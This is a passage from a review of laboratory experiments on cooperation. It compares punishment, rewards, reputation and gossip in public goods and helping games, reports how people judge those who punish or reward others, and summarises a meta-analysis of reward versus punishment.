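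Playing only one round also rules out revenge. Gächter and Herrmann still found antisocial punishment in one-round games in Russia, but hardly any in Switzerland. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, ran one-round games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Antisocial punishment differed little between the four countries. Contributions were lower in Morocco and Turkey, mostly because people there expected others to contribute less.

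The results from the four countries partly support the revenge explanation. Herrmann and colleagues had found a large gap between Turkish players and British or American ones, but it did not appear when the game had only one round. Repeated play may therefore widen the differences between societies, and revenge is an obvious possible cause, although the Russian results show that it can't be the only one.

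Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, list several reasons other than revenge for punishing contributors. Some players may want to get further ahead. At a leverage of 3, a free rider who spends 1 unit to take 3 from a contributor widens the gap between them by 2. Others may dislike people who make them look bad, or may punish by mistake. Weber and colleagues add long exposure to scarcity as a possible cause. Remedies that only prevent revenge would not address these other causes.

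### Remedies

One remedy is to let everybody see who punished whom, so that people who attack contributors risk their reputations. Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman tested this in 2015. When players knew only who had punished them in the current round, adding a stage for retaliating reduced cooperation and earnings. When everybody could punish everybody, had fuller information and saw a display of past behaviour, the additional punishment stages significantly increased cooperation.

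Full information alone did not help in Rennes, where groups that saw every punishment contributed less than the baseline groups. The main difference may be that the Rennes players got new labels every round, so they could not recognize someone who had taken revenge on a contributor in an earlier round.

Matthias Cinyabuguma and colleagues let players see whether each group member's recent punishments had gone to above-average, average or below-average contributors, but not whom anyone had punished. Players could then use this information to punish again. Those who had punished high contributors received the most punishment, but those who had punished low contributors also received more than those who had punished nobody. Denant-Boemont and colleagues, citing early versions of the study, report that earnings rose, while Andrighetto and colleagues say the published version found no gain in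 efficiency.

Explaining a punishment may help more. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people take revenge partly because a fine without an explanation looks like a personal attack. In one version of the Valencia experiment, players could add a message saying how much people ought to contribute and why. In another, anyone who counter-punished had to write a message to the target. A third version combined the two.

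| Groups with punishment and counter-punishment, middle ten rounds | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No messages | 10.0 |
| Message about what people ought to contribute | 15.0 |
| Compulsory message with counter-punishment | 15.4 |
| Both | 14.1 |

All three versions with messages differed significantly from the one without, but not from one another. Earnings were also higher with messages in the second half of this phase. When players chose among three reasons for contributing, more than 70 percent of the messages said that everyone would be better off, and no more than 10 percent threatened consequences. Players did not punish less when they could send messages, and the evidence that they retaliated less is mixed. The messages may therefore have worked mainly by helping groups agree on a target contribution. Many players used the compulsory messages to tell others how much to contribute.

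Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested group votes on punishments and rewards. In the 20-unit game, 184 students in Utrecht could spend 2 points to take 6 from another group member or to give that person 6. In one condition, every choice took effect. In a second, a punishment or reward took effect only if two of the target's three fellow group members chose that target, and in a third, only if all three did. Failed proposals cost nothing and stayed secret.

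| | Any one player can act | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishments that failed for lack of votes | – | 58% | 81% |
| Punishments of average or above-average contributors that failed | – | 91% | 98% |
| Rewards that failed for lack of votes | – | 72% | 97% |
| Rewards for below-average contributors that failed | – | 89% | 100% |

Requiring a vote blocked nearly all misdirected punishment, but it also stopped so much of the punishment aimed at free riders that contributions fell. Players contributed most when anyone could punish alone, less under majority rule, and least when all three had to agree. The difference between individual punishment and unanimity was significant in a simple comparison of sessions (p = 0.02), but the difference between individual punishment and majority rule was significant only under some statistical models.

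Marco Casari and Luigi Luini had found the opposite in groups of five, where punishment worked better if two players had to agree on it. Contributions under the voting rule were similar in the two studies. The results differed because Casari and Luini's players misused individual punishment much more, which left more for a vote to correct. A vote is therefore probably worth requiring only where antisocial punishment is common.

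The Utrecht experiment provides little evidence about revenge, because groups changed every round and players never learned who had punished them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that sharing responsibility for a punishment would make its target less likely to retaliate. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment in which players vote on a punishment and the target can then retaliate.

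### Rewards that ignore contributions

Rewards can also fail when people reward friends or free riders regardless of what they contribute. The clearest laboratory evidence is the token trading in Stoop and colleagues' public bad game. One reward group in the 2009 experiment showed the same pattern, but the others did not.

Players also misdirect rewards when they cannot trade favours. In Utrecht, where recipients could not know whom to repay, a third of the rewards players proposed were for people who had contributed less than the average of the others. Only a quarter of the punishments were for people who had contributed the average or more.

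The harm from rewarding free riders is less certain. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected rewarded free riders to contribute even less afterwards, but found no such effect, possibly because too few free riders were rewarded. They note that Tore Ellingsen and colleagues did find this effect among Romanian and American players. In that experiment, below-average contributors gave less the more rewards they had received.

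A reward gives people no reason to contribute if they receive it whatever they do. The risk of revenge discourages people from confronting free riders. A profitable friendship can do the same, since neither partner wants to end it just because the other didn't contribute.

Feuds lower players' earnings, while trading favours at a leverage above 1 raises them even if nobody contributes to the public good. The lack of contributions matters more when the public good serves people outside the group, as lower carbon emissions do, because those people lose the benefit and get none of the favours.

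In Utrecht, voting removed nearly all rewards for low contributors, but it also removed most rewards for high contributors. When all three other group members had to agree, contributions were no higher than with no rewards at all. Failed votes weaken rewards more than punishment, because contributors need to be rewarded in every round.

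## Experiments where a record follows players to new partners

People in fixed groups can trade favours and carry on feuds because they keep meeting. Researchers can rule out both by pairing each player with strangers who get no chance to return a favour or retaliate. They then show the player's choices to later partners. This leaves indirect reciprocity, which most of the reputation models assume.

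### Helping someone who cannot repay

These experiments usually use a helping game. In each round the computer pairs players at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up points to help the recipient, who gains more than the donor loses and makes no decision. In the version that Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004) describe in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, help costs the donor 6 points and gives the recipient 15. Before choosing, the donor sees how often the recipient has recently helped others, a count that researchers call an image score.

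A selfish player has no reason to help unless later donors refuse people with poor records. In the late 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in a computer simulation that cooperation can evolve among egoists in this way (MaxPlanckResearch, 2008). Wedekind and Milinski ran the first test on people in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000). Recipients who got help had better records on average than those who did not, and donors who seldom helped tended to save their help for people with good records. But the game lasted only six rounds, and donors may have helped to look good, since their choices went onto their own records.

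Seinen and Schram used many rounds and large groups in *Social status and group norms* (2006). Many donors responded to the recipient's record of helping, mostly by applying a standard for how often a person should have helped. Players in the same group came to share a standard, but the standards differed between groups, so a record that earned help in one group could lead to a refusal in another.

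### Generosity when nobody will know

Engelmann and Fischbacher tested whether donors help to reward people who have helped others or to build a good reputation for themselves. In their experiment, 80 students in Zurich played 80 rounds, and each student had a public record in either the first 40 rounds or the last 40. A donor without a public record had nothing to gain from helping. The table shows how often donors helped.

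| | Recipient had a public record | Recipient had none |
|---|---|---|
| Donor had a public record | 74% | 69% |
| Donor had none | 37% | 32% |

Donors without a public record still helped people with good records more than people with bad ones, which is clear evidence that some people reward good behaviour towards others even when they have nothing to gain. But a public record doubled the rate of helping, and a quarter of the players never helped without one. Among donors with a public record, helping stayed high until the last two rounds before the record lost its value, when it dropped to roughly the level of donors without one.

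Players also seemed to know how good a record they needed. A record of helping in four of the last five chances brought the highest expected earnings in all five sessions, and it was also the most common public record overall.

Players who cared most about their own records, helping at least twice as often when they had a public record, earned 19 percent more than their session's average, and the rest earned 22 percent less than average. Players who based their help on the recipient's record earned somewhat less than those who ignored it, though the difference was not significant. Donors gain nothing by judging others, so they have an incentive to leave the judging to someone else, the same second-order free riding problem as with peer punishment.

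As in the models of image scoring, a refusal counts against the donor even if the recipient deserved it. This is probably why donors with a public record paid less attention to the recipient's record than donors without one (p < 0.05, when recipients had full records). Richer records should reduce the problem, and Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found that donors helped more when they also learned how the recipient's previous partner had behaved. In a 2001 experiment, Milinski and colleagues gave players this kind of information. The players made some use of it but still mostly judged people by whether they had helped. Engelmann and Fischbacher suspect that a laboratory session is too short for people to learn to keep track of who deserved what.

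### Linking the record to a public good

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested whether people would contribute to a public good to protect their standing in a helping game. They put 114 students in Hamburg into 19 groups of six, where each student played under a made-up name that stayed the same throughout. In a public goods round, each player either put 2.50 marks into a pool or kept them, and the experimenters doubled the pool and shared it equally. In a helping round, each player was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could give up 2.50 marks so that the recipient received 4. A screen showed everyone the recipient's past choices in both games, and no two players ever met again with their roles reversed.

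Ten groups alternated between a public goods game and a helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the public goods game and then eight of the helping game. Contributions fell sharply in the groups that played the public goods rounds first (p < 0.0001) but did not decline significantly in the alternating groups (p = 0.40), which also earned more from the pool.

Every group then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow and told the rest nothing. Contributions fell in the groups that knew their records no longer mattered and held up in the others. This comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment, because groups with the same history played the same rounds and differed only in what they expected.

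Without being asked to, donors were more likely to refuse help to players who had kept their money in the previous public goods round (p = 0.005). Their choices rewarded contributors and penalized free riders.

Each mark in the pool returned a third of a mark to the player who contributed it, so a player who kept 2.50 marks gained 1.67 marks. Being refused help cost that player 4 marks. Free riding therefore lost money if it raised the chance of a refusal in the next helping round by more than about 42 percentage points. Because the choice stayed on screen in later rounds, a smaller rise could be enough to make it unprofitable.

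Refusing help saves the donor money, as withholding a reward did in the 2009 experiment. The pair loses only the 1.50 marks that the help would have created. A stranger who is refused help also cannot retaliate by withholding rewards, as a member of a fixed group can. But the donor still risks a worse record.

The helping rounds also let players penalise a single free rider while still contributing to the pool, which the basic public goods game does not allow.

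### Checking that the record is the cause

Switching between two games might raise contributions for some other reason, such as overloading players with information. Semmann (2003), in his doctoral thesis *Human Cooperative Behavior*, describes a test he ran with Milinski and Krambeck. They gave each of 120 students two made-up names, and only choices made under one of them appeared on the screen in the helping rounds. Players knew which name they were using. The table covers the 15 public goods rounds at the end of the game.

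| Groups | Contributed under the visible name | Contributed under the hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| Visible name first | 63% | 44% |
| Hidden name first | 66% | 48% |

Contributions were significantly higher under the visible name in both orders (p = 0.047 and p = 0.009), and players earned more from those rounds. The same people in the same group changed their behaviour as soon as the name changed, which shows how deliberate reputation building can be. They still contributed almost half the time under the hidden name, and Semmann acknowledges that playing both games may have raised contributions somewhat.

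Engelmann and Fischbacher also object that donors in the 2002 experiment's helping rounds belonged to the same group as the recipients, so a free rider in the public goods game had cost them money. Their refusals to help free riders could therefore have been direct reciprocity.

Semmann and his colleagues tested this with 228 students in 19 groups of 12. Each group split into two halves for the public goods rounds, and the experimenters then swapped some players between the halves for the helping rounds. Some donors had therefore shared a pool with the recipient, while others had only seen the recipient's choices on the screen. Donors who had only seen the choices had lost nothing to the recipient, but they still refused free riders more often than they refused contributors (p = 0.01). They refused free riders about as often as donors from the free rider's own pool did (p = 0.74).

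People who had not suffered from the free riding also penalised it, which answers the objection. The result is weaker evidence that personal experience makes no difference, because 45 percent of the players said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had not been aware whether they shared a pool with the recipient, and few of the others said they often used the information.

Reputation also brought rewards to people who helped outsiders. In another experiment in the thesis, members of a group could help one another and donate to UNICEF while the others watched. The researchers secretly instructed one student in each of 12 groups either always or never to donate to UNICEF. Group members who could help this student refused 52 percent of the time if the student never donated, and 30 percent of the time if the student always did.

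The generous students each gave UNICEF 40 marks over 16 rounds but received only about 13 marks more in help than the students who gave nothing. Contributing in the public goods experiment was much cheaper, because part of each contribution came back to the contributor through the pool. Reputation can probably support a public good more easily when its rewards need to cover only a small loss.

### Adding punishment

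If refusing help costs little as a penalty, people with access to records should have little use for punishment. Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested this in a 2006 study. They divided students at the University of Erfurt into groups of eight to play 20 rounds. Before each round, players chose between a game with records and a game with both records and punishment, according to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006). In a separate experiment, players chose between a game with only punishment and a game with neither punishment nor records.

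In both experiments, about 70 percent of the players began by choosing the version without punishment. But when both versions had records, players increasingly moved to the one that also had punishment. They punished about two thirds less there than players who had punishment without records, and the free riders who were punished lost significantly more. The researchers interpret this to mean that withholding help is enough to discipline most people, which leaves punishment for the worst offenders.

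Contributions were highest in the version with both. The Max Planck Society calls the game "enormously efficient" under these rules, citing the higher contributions and the fall in punishment, but gives no figures for net earnings. Both changes should raise earnings. Harsher individual punishments would offset some of the gain, but probably not much because there were so few.

Players chose which version to join, so the difference in contributions may not come from the rules alone. People willing to cooperate may have gathered where they could punish those who weren't. Like the voters in the experiment by Sutter and colleagues, most people avoided punishment at first, but their later moves between versions suggest that they changed their minds after seeing what happened without it.

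In 2009, Aljaž Ule, Arthur Schram, Arno Riedl and Timothy Cason added punishment to the helping game. They had 140 people play 100 rounds in random, anonymous pairs, and each donor saw the recipient's recent choices as a donor. Some donors could only help or do nothing, while others could also pay to hurt the recipient. MindBlog's *Indirect reward and punishment* (2009) reproduces the published summary and takes the main lesson to be that cooperation does best when people can both reward and punish strangers.

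When donors could not hurt anyone, players who ignored the records and refused to help earned the most. When donors could hurt others, players who rewarded partners with good records earned the most. Few players punished strangers, and those who did earned little.

This fits Engelmann and Fischbacher's finding that players do not profit from judging others when refusing to help is the only penalty. But second-order free riding remains, because the players who reward good records leave others to pay for the punishment. In a population that learned only from earnings, punishers would gradually disappear, and rewarding would then lose its advantage. One hundred rounds may be too few for that to happen, especially if some people punish out of anger.

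### Gossip

In all these experiments the computer compiled the records. In ordinary life such information often spreads by gossip, as *Reputation based cooperation* notes, so somebody has to choose to pass it on. Gossip takes the speaker very little effort, and a free rider who never learns who talked has nobody to retaliate against. In 2016, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange compared gossip with punishment in public goods games and concluded that gossip promoted cooperation more efficiently.

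Gossip gives a free rider little reason to change unless the people who hear it will meet the free rider later and can respond, such as by refusing help or choosing another partner. People who gossip can also exaggerate or lie, which is not possible when a computer compiles the record.

### Visible contributions within a fixed group

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, tested what happens when players can see each other's contributions in a game closer to real work. They had 120 people at University College London play a video game in groups of five. Players earned money by collecting apples from an orchard. The apples grew more slowly as a nearby river filled with pollution, and stopped growing if the river got too dirty. Cleaning the river helped everybody but left the cleaner less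 time to collect apples.

Each group played seven rounds of about two minutes in which every player had a different colour and a bar on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. They also played seven rounds in which the other players all looked alike and each player saw only their own bar. Half of the groups played the first version first, and half played the second. Groups cleaned more and earned more when players could tell one another apart (p < 0.0001 for both). Players also took turns at cleaning more often, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

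The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the experiment to test a computer model in which simulated players learn by trial and error. When the simulated players had a built-in dislike of contributing less than the others, the model reproduced the human pattern, including the turn-taking. The researchers note that other explanations could also fit.

The human result shows that people contribute more when others can see who contributes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. The groups stayed together, so a player's record never followed them to new partners. Players in both versions could also spend 4 points to take 40 from someone else. With distinct colours and visible bars, they could aim those fines at free riders, and free riders could recognise who might fine them. The rise in cleaning may therefore come partly from better-aimed punishment, and separating that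 effect from reputation would require a version without fines.

Taking turns may depend on players being able to identify one another. A player who has just cleaned can go back to the apples and expect somebody else to take over only if the others know whose turn it is. A public record can help a group divide the work fairly, even when everyone is willing to do their share.

### Laboratory records and ordinary reputations

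The records in these experiments are complete, correct and free to look up. In the river game, part of the map was out of view 94 percent of the time, yet the bars still showed players who had been cleaning. People in offices and neighbourhoods see only part of what others do and rely on guesses and hearsay for the rest. Mistakes matter more in a group, and Wei and colleagues find that each kind of error they model, including mistaken good and bad reputations, reduces the number of social rules under which group cooperation is stable.

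Laboratory players also cannot get rid of a bad record. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, donors helped people without a record almost as often, on average, as people with one, so anyone with a poor record would gain by starting again under a new name. Semmann similarly notes that visitors to another village may profit from free riding there unless gossip reaches home.

Players in a session also learn the same rules and see the same few choices, whereas people outside the lab can disagree about which behaviour deserves credit. Semmann suggests that a reputation may not carry over between cultures with different standards, and Seinen and Schram found that groups within a single experiment developed different standards.

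Laboratory experiments probably understate the power of reputation in some ways. Semmann's players drew their cables from a tangled bunch and collected their pay in envelopes marked with made-up names, so not even the experimenters could link a person to a choice. The players' reputations lasted only until they left the room, whereas reputations in everyday life can affect friendships and jobs for years. Engelmann and Fischbacher add that people who know each other may remember someone's past conduct through the feelings it aroused, which is hard when a player is known only by a number or an invented name.

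## How people judge those who reward and those who punish

Players in the helping games earned a good reputation by contributing, and people who pay to reward or punish others might earn one too. If others then trusted them more, gave them money or chose them as partners, these benefits could cover the cost, and people would no longer gain by leaving the job to someone else. But punishing could also damage a person's reputation, because it harms somebody and onlookers can't always tell whether the punisher is defending the group or bullying.

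### Trust in people who punish free riders

Barclay (2006) ran four studies at McMaster University in Canada, reported in *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment*. Students played a public goods game in groups of four under fixed pseudonyms, and each unit a player spent on punishment took three units from the person punished. In three of the studies, the other players were computer programs that the participants believed were people.

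In the first study, 52 students played five rounds with a persistent free rider and then rated hypothetical people who did or did not punish non-contributors. They considered punishers more trustworthy, more concerned for the group and more worthy of respect, but not nicer.

The other studies measured these opinions with a trust game played for money. One player receives 10 lab dollars, worth one Canadian dollar, and can send any part of them to another player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the recipient decides how much to return, so the sender gains only if the recipient is trustworthy. Barclay asked participants how much they would send to each member of their group.

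After one round of the public goods game, 22 students trusted a punisher no more than an equally generous player who had not punished, and 15 of them sent both the same amount of money. After five rounds, another 27 students sent the punisher more on average (p = 0.048). Sixteen still treated the two alike, while nine of the other 11 favoured the punisher. The extra trust came from participants who had punished a lot themselves. Barclay suspects that five rounds gave people time to see that the free rider deserved punishment and that punishing worked, but the study didn't test these reasons separately.

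In the last study, 60 students played with one another. Barclay counted a punishment as justified if the punisher had given more than the target and had not passed over anyone who had given less than the target. Of the punishments, 64 were justified and 49 were not. Compared with others in their group, players attracted more trust the more justified punishment they gave (p = 0.032) and less the more unjustified punishment they gave (p = 0.031). Justified punishers also earned no less in total than the rest of their group, so the extra trust seems to have covered what they spent on punishing.

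People who trust a punisher do not necessarily want to reward them, however, because they can profit from sending money to a trustworthy partner but gain nothing from giving a reward. In the five-round study, participants learned that another player had sent them 8 dollars, which became 24. They returned an average of 10.3 dollars if the sender was the punisher and 12.9 if it was the non-punisher. Only eight people faced each sender and the difference was not significant, but there is no evidence here that participants wanted to repay the punisher.

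### Support for rewarders but not for punishers

In Kiyonari and Barclay's *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008), players could reward or punish one another for how they had treated contributors and free riders. In three experiments, players supported those who rewarded contributors, either by rewarding them or by punishing people who had failed to reward. They did not support those who punished free riders in either of these ways. They approved of punishers no more than of non-punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to do anything to enforce cooperation.

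In the talk *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, which summarises this line of work, Kiyonari adds that players rewarded rewarders often enough to cover the cost of rewarding. Someone who rewards contributors then loses nothing by it, and second-order free riding no longer has an advantage. Punishers do not recover their costs in this way. Supporting either group still costs money, but players were willing to pay to support rewarders and seldom paid to support punishers.

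Rewarding rewarders and punishing people who fail to reward also sustained cooperation in the model by Okada and colleagues. The model assumes that the same people act at both levels. *Within-Individual Associations among Third-Party Intervention Strategies* gives this assumption some support, finding that people who helped the victims of unfair treatment also tended to reward generosity, while people who punished did not.

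There is less evidence for models such as Sasaki and Uchida's, in which people lose their good reputation if they fail to punish. Barclay found no clear case of anyone punishing a non-punisher among the 113 punishments in his last study, and his participants who played five rounds punished the computer player who ignored the free rider no more than the one who acted. However, some players in Rennes did punish non-punishers.

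### Punishing the offender or compensating the victim

Members of a group benefit when a free rider reforms, so their motives for punishing are mixed. Many researchers have therefore studied third parties, outsiders who see one person treat another selfishly and can pay to do something about it.

*Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment, published by Raihani and Bshary in 2015, in which observers gave more money to third parties who had punished a selfish person than to those who had done nothing, and still more to those who had compensated the victim. The observers played a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot give anything back, so the money was a reward and not an investment. In Kiyonari and Barclay's result, by contrast, punishers got nothing, but the order is the same.

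To find out what people admire, Li and colleagues described a case to 103 students in Shanghai. One person kept 8 of 10 yuan and gave 2 to another. A third party with 10 yuan could spend some of it to take the same amount from the first person or to give the same amount to the second. The students rated the third party from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Spent by the third party | Punisher: nice | Compensator: nice | Punisher: trustworthy | Compensator: trustworthy |
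|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 yuan | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 yuan | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 yuan | 2.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Ratings for concern for the group and for respectability followed the same pattern as trustworthiness, so punishing earned as much trust per yuan as compensating did, and the two differed only in niceness ratings. Each of these third parties could only punish or only compensate. When third parties could choose between the two, students thought better of those who compensated.

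People seem to anticipate this. In a further study, third parties who could choose either option preferred to punish when nobody would find out and to compensate when others would know. Li and colleagues also cite work by Rockenbach and Milinski in which punishers paid to hide their punishment.

### What a good name is worth

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, recruited 2,253 people online to measure how much money a reputation for punishing or for compensating is worth. Third parties had 50 cents and could spend up to 45 of them, at a one-to-one rate, on punishing someone who had divided money unfairly or on compensating the victim. Each third party had only one of these options. In some treatments, a bystander then saw what two third parties had spent and chose one of them for a trust game.

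| | Could punish | Could compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount spent | 9 cents | 16 cents |
| Spent nothing | 58% | 29% |
| Bystander chose the higher spender | 36 of 56 pairs (64%) | 63 of 65 pairs (97%) |

Bystanders sent an average of 18 cents, which became 54, and third parties returned about a third. Playing the trust game was therefore worth about 36 cents to a third party. Spending more than the rival raised a punisher's chance of selection from 36 to 64 percent, a gain of about 10 cents, and raised a compensator's from 3 to 97 percent, a gain of about 34 cents. The averages in the table imply that people who spent anything on punishment or compensation spent a little over 20 cents. On this rough estimate, the gain from being selected exceeded the cost of compensation but covered only about half the cost of punishment. The estimate leaves out later meetings, which could make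 either one worthwhile. About half of the third parties and bystanders in the study also got at least one comprehension question wrong.

Once the partners were set, bystanders sent more money to those who had spent more, and it made no significant difference whether they had punished or compensated. Compensation mattered mainly when bystanders were choosing a partner. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, also found that people preferred compensators as partners, across 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants. Even observers who were inclined to punish had this preference.

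### Punishment as a signal

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, use a model of costly signalling to explain why people might see punishing someone as a sign of trustworthiness. In such a model, an act signals a hidden quality because people who have that quality lose less by performing it. Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy people lose less overall by punishing selfishness. Such people profit from lasting cooperation, so they gain more from deterring harm to others, and they have more partners to protect them from retaliation.

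Suppose an observer can choose among 100 trustworthy and 100 exploitative people, and gains 1 from each trustworthy partner but loses 2 from each exploitative one. The observer would lose 100 by accepting everybody. Punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40 of the trustworthy people and 10 of the exploitative ones, so an observer who accepts only punishers gains 40 − 20 = 20.

Now suppose that people can also help others directly, and that helping is easy for 90 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of exploitative ones. Among the punishers, 4 of the 40 trustworthy people and 9 of the 10 exploitative ones do not help. An observer who accepted these 13 people would gain 4 from the trustworthy ones and lose 18 from the exploitative ones, a net loss of 14. The observer should now look for helpers and ignore punishment, and people who punished only to make a good impression should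 stop.

Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs. One member of each pair first played a game with other people, as a third party who could punish somebody for refusing to share, as the person deciding whether to share, or in both roles. The other member saw these choices and decided how much money to send the first in a trust game.

| | Could only punish | Could only help | Could do both |
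|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | – | 30% |
| Extra share of the money sent to punishers | 16 points | – | 4 points |
| Extra share returned by punishers | 8 points | – | None |
| Share who helped | – | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share of the money sent to helpers | – | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share returned by helpers | – | 25 points | 22 points |

When punishing was the only available signal, people trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Both differences nearly vanished once people could also help. The option to punish did not weaken helping as a signal of trustworthiness.

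People might also treat punishers better out of fear. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2010) presents a model in which punishers receive more help because their reputation makes them threatening. To test for fear, Jordan and colleagues replaced the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can pay to reject a low offer, so people have reason to offer more to a vengeful recipient. Punishers were offered only 3 points more than non-punishers in this game, compared with 16 points more in the trust game, so observers mostly saw punishment as a sign of trustworthiness.

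The experiment did not vary how much punishing or helping cost different people, so it supports the model's predictions but not its explanation of why punishing costs trustworthy people less. Ozaki and Ihara (2025) still say that too little research has examined whether punishers gain a reputation for trustworthiness.

### When people dislike punishers

Mifune, Li and Okuda (2020), in *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, asked 107 Japanese students to judge punishers in two scenarios. In the first, one of three contributors in a public goods game punished the free rider. In the second, an outsider punished someone who had kept all the money instead of sharing it with a partner. The students rated the outsider who punished above one who did not, but rated the contributor who punished below one who did not.

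Revenge may not fully explain the low ratings of punishers who had lost money to the free rider, because another 127 students who read about a public goods game also rated outsiders who punished a free rider below outsiders who did not. A difference in leverage might also have mattered, since each yen spent on punishment took away three yen in the public goods game and two in the other game.

*Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* (Li and Mifune, 2023) used a leverage of 3 throughout and varied the free rider's motive. Some free riders chose first, when they might have feared that nobody else would contribute. Others chose last, after everybody else had contributed, which looks like greed. In the larger of two studies, with 602 participants, people thought worse of the free riders who chose last but no better of those who punished them. People again judged punishers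 less favorably than non-punishers in the public goods game and more favorably in a two-person game.

Both gaps were small in the larger study, explaining about 3 percent and 1 percent of the variation in ratings. In the smaller study, with 240 students, the punisher's disadvantage explained 37 percent. Only one of three contributors in the smaller study had punished, so the punisher stood out, while the larger study showed participants one punisher and one non-punisher. Li and Mifune suggest that the rest of the difference between the results may come from the difference between a group and a pair.

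| Experiment | Setting | What the judges did | Punishers compared with non-punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclay, one round | Public goods game | Sent money in a trust game | No difference |
| Barclay, five rounds | Public goods game | Sent money in a trust game | Better |
| Kiyonari and Barclay | Cooperative game | Rewarded, punished and rated | No better |
| Mifune and colleagues | Public goods game | Rated a scenario | Worse |
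| Li and Mifune | Public goods game | Rated a scenario | Worse |
| Li and Mifune | Two-person game with an outsider | Rated a scenario | Better |
| Jordan and colleagues | Two-person game with an outsider | Sent money in a trust game | Better, but barely if they could also help |

The disliked punishers also paid to punish, so whether a punisher pays cannot explain the disagreement. The amount paid does seem to matter among third parties. In *The price you pay*, Nelissen (2008) varied how much punishers spent and found that their reputation depended on it. In the Shanghai scenarios, a larger payment also meant a harsher punishment, so the students may have admired either the payment or the harshness.

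The punisher's motive matters when people can observe it. Barclay's participants trusted justified punishers and distrusted the others, though after only one round they did not yet favour the punisher. In the Japanese studies, every judge who disliked punishers had read about a single round, in which punishment could not raise later contributions. Punishment left the free rider and the punisher with 1,500 yen each and the other two contributors with 2,000 each. Some judges may have seen only waste, but that can't be the full explanation, because punishing also came too late to change anything in the two-person games.

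Punishers were almost never judged by the people they had punished. In Barclay's first study, participants who had lost money for contributing little rated punishers no differently than other participants did, but they were rating hypothetical people. In his last study, players often retaliated. *Both Loved and Feared* suggests that only dominant people may be able to gain a good reputation by punishing. The likely reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that others are afraid to take revenge on them.

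### Are rewards safer for a person's reputation?

Rewarders and compensators did at least as well as punishers in nearly every comparison, and observers didn't have to judge whether they were acting out of spite. But a reward system also makes it easier for people who can't afford to give, or don't want to, to lose a good reputation by doing nothing. In the Shanghai scenarios, a third party who declined to punish scored 5.0 for niceness, while one who declined to compensate scored 2.0. Batistoni and colleagues found that people who gave nothing to a victim were less trustworthy than people who did not punish, and that bystanders almost never chose the less generous of two compensators.

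A reputation for rewarding may also do little to direct rewards to people who deserve them. Li and colleagues report that in a study by Ozono and Watabe, punishers lost their good reputation if they punished cooperators, but people who gave money kept theirs even when the recipient was not a victim. If so, a player can look generous by rewarding a friend who free rides. Kiyonari and Barclay's players supported those who rewarded cooperators, but the summary of their results does not show whether they also supported people who rewarded everyone.

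Preferences also depend on the role. Batistoni and colleagues cite evidence that people choose punishers over compensators when they want a tough leader. Most comparisons with punishers involve compensators, who repair a harm, rather than people who reward contributors to a public good. None of these experiments followed rewarders and punishers through a long game with fixed identities to see whose reputation earned them more after costs.

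## Meta-analyses and the 360-condition experiment

Many of the laboratory experiments had too few groups to distinguish a moderate difference between rewards and punishment from chance. Some researchers have pooled many such studies in a meta-analysis, and others have run one very large experiment that varied many features of the game at once.

### Pooling 187 results

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) collected 187 results from 76 papers and unpublished data sets. Each result compared cooperation in a game with rewards or punishment to cooperation in a control game without them. The games included public goods games, prisoner's dilemmas and games with a shared resource.

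The meta-analyses put the results on a common scale, d, which is the difference in average cooperation between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the observations spread. If the standard deviation of contributions is 6 units, a d of 0.70 means punishment raised average contributions by 4.2 units.

The table shows their estimates. The range for the difference is a rough calculation from their published confidence intervals.

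| Games | Punishment (d) | Reward (d) | Difference, with 95% range | p value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.41) | 0.09 |
| One-shot | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.38) | 0.16 |
| Repeated | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 (−0.23 to 0.35) | 0.70 |

Rewards and punishment both raised cooperation, and both worked much better in repeated games. Balliet and colleagues describe the two overall effects as "statistically equivalent" and see no strong reason to think that one motivates cooperation better than the other.

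### Equivalent or merely not different

A p value of 0.09 is weak evidence of a difference, but it is not evidence that there is none. To show that two effects are equivalent, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check that the plausible range for the true difference stays within that limit.

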